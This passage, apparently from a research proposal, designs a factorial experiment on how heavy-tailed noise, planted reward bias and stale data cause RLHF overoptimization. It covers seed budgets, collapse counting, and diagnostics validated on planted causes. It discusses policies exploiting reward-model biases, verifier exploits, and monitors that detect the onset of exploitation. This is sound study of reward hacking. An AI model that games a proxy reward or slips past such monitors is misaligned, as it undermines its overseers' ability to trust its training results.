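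If a run doesn't reach 250 nats within a fixed number of steps, the analysis would use its final checkpoint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues excluded two of their eight biased combinations because 48% and 30% of the responses had reached the length limit, which triggered a rule set in advance. This experiment should keep such runs, since runaway length is one of the harms under study.

### Dividing one loss among three causes

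The following losses are invented to show how the analysis would work.

| Causes present | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 0.1 |
| Bias | 0.3 |
| Stale data | 0.2 |
| Noise and bias | 0.4 |
| Noise and stale data | 0.3 |
| Bias and stale data | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.9 |

"None" here means light-tailed noise, a harmless bonus and on-policy data, so the effect of noise is the effect of changing its tail.

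The table contains four comparisons for each cause, one for every combination of the other two. Heavy-tailed noise adds 0.1 in all four, so its average effect is 0.10. Bias adds 0.3 twice and 0.6 twice, which averages 0.45. Stale data adds 0.2 twice and 0.5 twice, which averages 0.35. Bias and stale data together add 0.8, which is 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, 0.3 and 0.2. This extra 0.30 is the same with or without heavy-tailed noise.

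Experimenters who saw only part of the table would get different answers depending on which part they saw. If they started with all three causes and removed each one separately, the loss would fall by 0.1 without the noise, 0.6 without the bias and 0.5 with updated data. These reductions add up to 1.2, more than the total loss of 0.9. If they started with no causes and added each one separately, the loss would rise by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which adds up to only 0.6. The first total includes the extra 0.30 twice because removing either the bias or the stale data eliminates it. The second total omits it because it arises only when both are present.

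The average effects do add up to 0.9, because averaging assigns half of the extra loss to each of the two causes. This even split is a convention, and the averages would no longer add up to the exact total if all three causes together had a further effect that no pair had. The order of repairs is more useful to a developer. Removing the bias first reduces the loss by 0.6, and then updating the data reduces it by another 0.2. If the data is updated first, that reduces the loss by 0.5, and then removing the bias reduces it by another 0.3.

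It is tempting to save money by running only half of the cells. With the three single-cause cells and the full cell, the estimated effect of noise would be

(0.1 + 0.9)/2 − (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25,

which is two and a half times the correct value. The design cannot separate the effect of noise from the interaction between bias and stale data, so half of that interaction ends up in the estimate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could run half of their 16 combinations because, with four features, their design kept single effects separate from interactions between pairs. It still could not tell some of the pairs apart.

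### How many runs it takes

Every run helps estimate every average effect. With n seeds per cell and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error is σ/√(2n) for an average effect and twice that for the interaction. If σ is 0.15, ten seeds per cell give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of roughly 0.1 or an interaction of roughly 0.2, which would be enough for the invented example. An experiment with only a control and three single-cause cells would need 160 runs instead of 80 for the same precision, and it could not measure interactions.

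All eight cells should use the same ten seeds, with the same prompt order. Each seed then provides its own estimate of every effect, and the experimenter can use a sign-flip test to check whether these estimates tend to have the same sign. With five seeds, the test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.06, even if all five estimates have the same sign.

These calculations assume that runs vary moderately, but heavy-tailed noise may leave most runs unharmed and ruin a few. Suppose one run in ten collapses and loses 3 points. A single cell with ten seeds would have a 35% chance of showing no collapse. The full set of 40 heavy-tailed runs would almost certainly include at least one collapse, but the average effect of 0.3 points would be only about two standard errors from zero.

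Counting collapses could still miss a difference between heavy and light tails. Four collapses in 40 heavy-tailed runs and none in 40 light-tailed ones give a p-value of 0.12, and it takes six against none to bring it below 0.05. The experimenter should therefore reserve extra seeds for this comparison and state beforehand when they will be used. The experimenter should also fix in advance the definition of a collapse, the four main comparisons (the three average effects and the interaction between bias and stale data), the correction for multiple comparisons, and the last checkpoint. The reversal that Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed shows that a convenient choice of stopping point could easily decide the result.

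### Planted causes as positive controls

The invented percentages of blame would apply only to the causes the experimenter added, at the strengths the experimenter chose. They would not explain what is wrong with an ordinary reward model. Finding that out requires a diagnostic, and the eight cells can serve as positive controls for testing one because their causes are known. A diagnostic must identify those causes correctly before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

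| Diagnostic | Cells where it should respond |
|---|---|
| Heavy tail in the error that remains after accounting for known features | Heavy-tailed noise |
| Feature grows during training, and edits that change only that feature raise the score | Planted bias |
| Error grows with distance from the training data among responses with similar features | Stale data |
| Top-ranked responses are worse than average | Any cell where true reward ends below the base policy's average |

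Each of the first three diagnostics would be tested on 40 runs with the cause it is meant to detect and 40 without it. An analyst who doesn't know which causes are present in each run would choose the thresholds on half of the seeds and test them on the other half. Results for cells with several causes should be reported separately because those cells are the hardest to diagnose, especially where bias and stale data make answers both longer and less familiar.

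Wang, Hao and colleagues used planted biases in this way to test methods that search training logs for the start of exploitation. Their detection agent, which compares early and late responses, found the exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates fell a total of 11 steps outside the reference intervals across those runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined responses one step at a time, each missed three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it measured missed cases but not false alarms. Each run had a single bias, and the team left combinations of biases for future work.

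A positive control can itself fail, so the experimenter should confirm that the planted cause had its intended effect before counting a missed detection as an error. In two runs of that study, the policy never exploited the bias, so a detector that found nothing would have been right. The policy may also be unable to produce the feature reliably. When instructed to use the required format, the policy in that study did so only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues required each planted change in their two main features to have the intended direction and to be at least three times as large as the accidental changes in other features. All 16 changes passed on ordinary responses, and 15 passed on responses from the trained policies.

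A diagnostic that passes this test may still be unreliable for some reward models. Suppose it detects 90% of the cases where heavy-tailed errors cause the decline and gives a false positive in 10% of the others. If heavy-tailed errors are the cause in one reward model out of ten, only half of the positive results will be correct. Planted causes may also be stronger than natural ones, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the planted causes at half strength.

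The experimenter would then apply the diagnostics that pass to an ordinary reward model, trained on human comparisons, whose policy shows a decline. People or automatic tests of correctness would have to supply the true reward. If the diagnostics point to a length bias and stale data, the experimenter would test no repair, each repair alone, and both together, restarting from the base policy each time. These four conditions are enough to reveal an interaction. If the experimenter tested the repairs only separately, the losses attributed to the two causes could again add up to more than the whole loss. The experimenter should also track features that the repairs do not target, because a repair can shift the problem to them, as the length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* probably did.

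### What could mislead the experimenter

The gold model has its own biases. If it favors long answers, its scores will understate the harm from a planted length bias. Using one gold model for the labels and another for evaluation helps, because a score that has influenced training is no longer a neutral measure, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* notes about its own audited runs. But two gold models may share a bias, so human raters should also compare responses from the peak with responses from the end. With 400 comparisons per cell, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

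Heavy-tailed noise leaves the proxy more accurate at ranking than light-tailed noise of equal variance, so cells can differ in accuracy as well as in the planted cause. To check whether the extra accuracy hides some of the harm from heavy tails, the experimenter can add 20 runs that repeat the cell with heavy tails alone and the cell with all three causes. These runs use larger noise, chosen so that the proxy is as accurate as in the light-tailed cells.

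The spread of the scores matters too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) combined several reward models with several starting policies and found that low accuracy and low variance can each limit the improvement in true reward. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the spread differed between reward models by a factor of up to 1.56, which under RLOO acts like a different learning rate. The late reversal remained when they equalized the initial spread, so differences in spread had not caused it.

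A comparison can be unfair even when the graders start with equal accuracy. In a toy problem, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) always started with a grader that accepted two-thirds of responses, 30% of which were exploits. Changing only the kinds of responses that the grader rejected changed whether and when correctness declined.

Retraining adds another problem because each new reward model makes somewhat different errors. Stale and on-policy cells share a retraining schedule, so this happens equally often in both, and the planted noise stays the same because it is outside the reward model. The interval between retrainings still matters. In the length example with a = 15, suppose the experimenter optimizes fully before each refit and then refits on only the newest responses. Average length first rises to 15 standard deviations above normal. The refitted model gives length a weight of −2,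 so the next policy goes to 30 below normal, and the one after that to 105 above. On-policy data would then appear to make overoptimization worse. Retraining every 10 nats on all the data should prevent such swings.

The proxies will also have natural errors, so the loss in the cell with the fewest planted causes probably won't be zero. A substantial loss there would mean that unplanted causes contribute to it, and these may interact with the planted ones. Larger proxies should reduce this problem, but they may also change the effects being studied. For example, a reward model with more capacity might extrapolate better from stale data, which would shrink the interaction with bias. The most informative follow-up would repeat the four light-tailed cells with a policy and proxies of about 8 billion parameters, which takes 40 more runs at ten seeds per cell.
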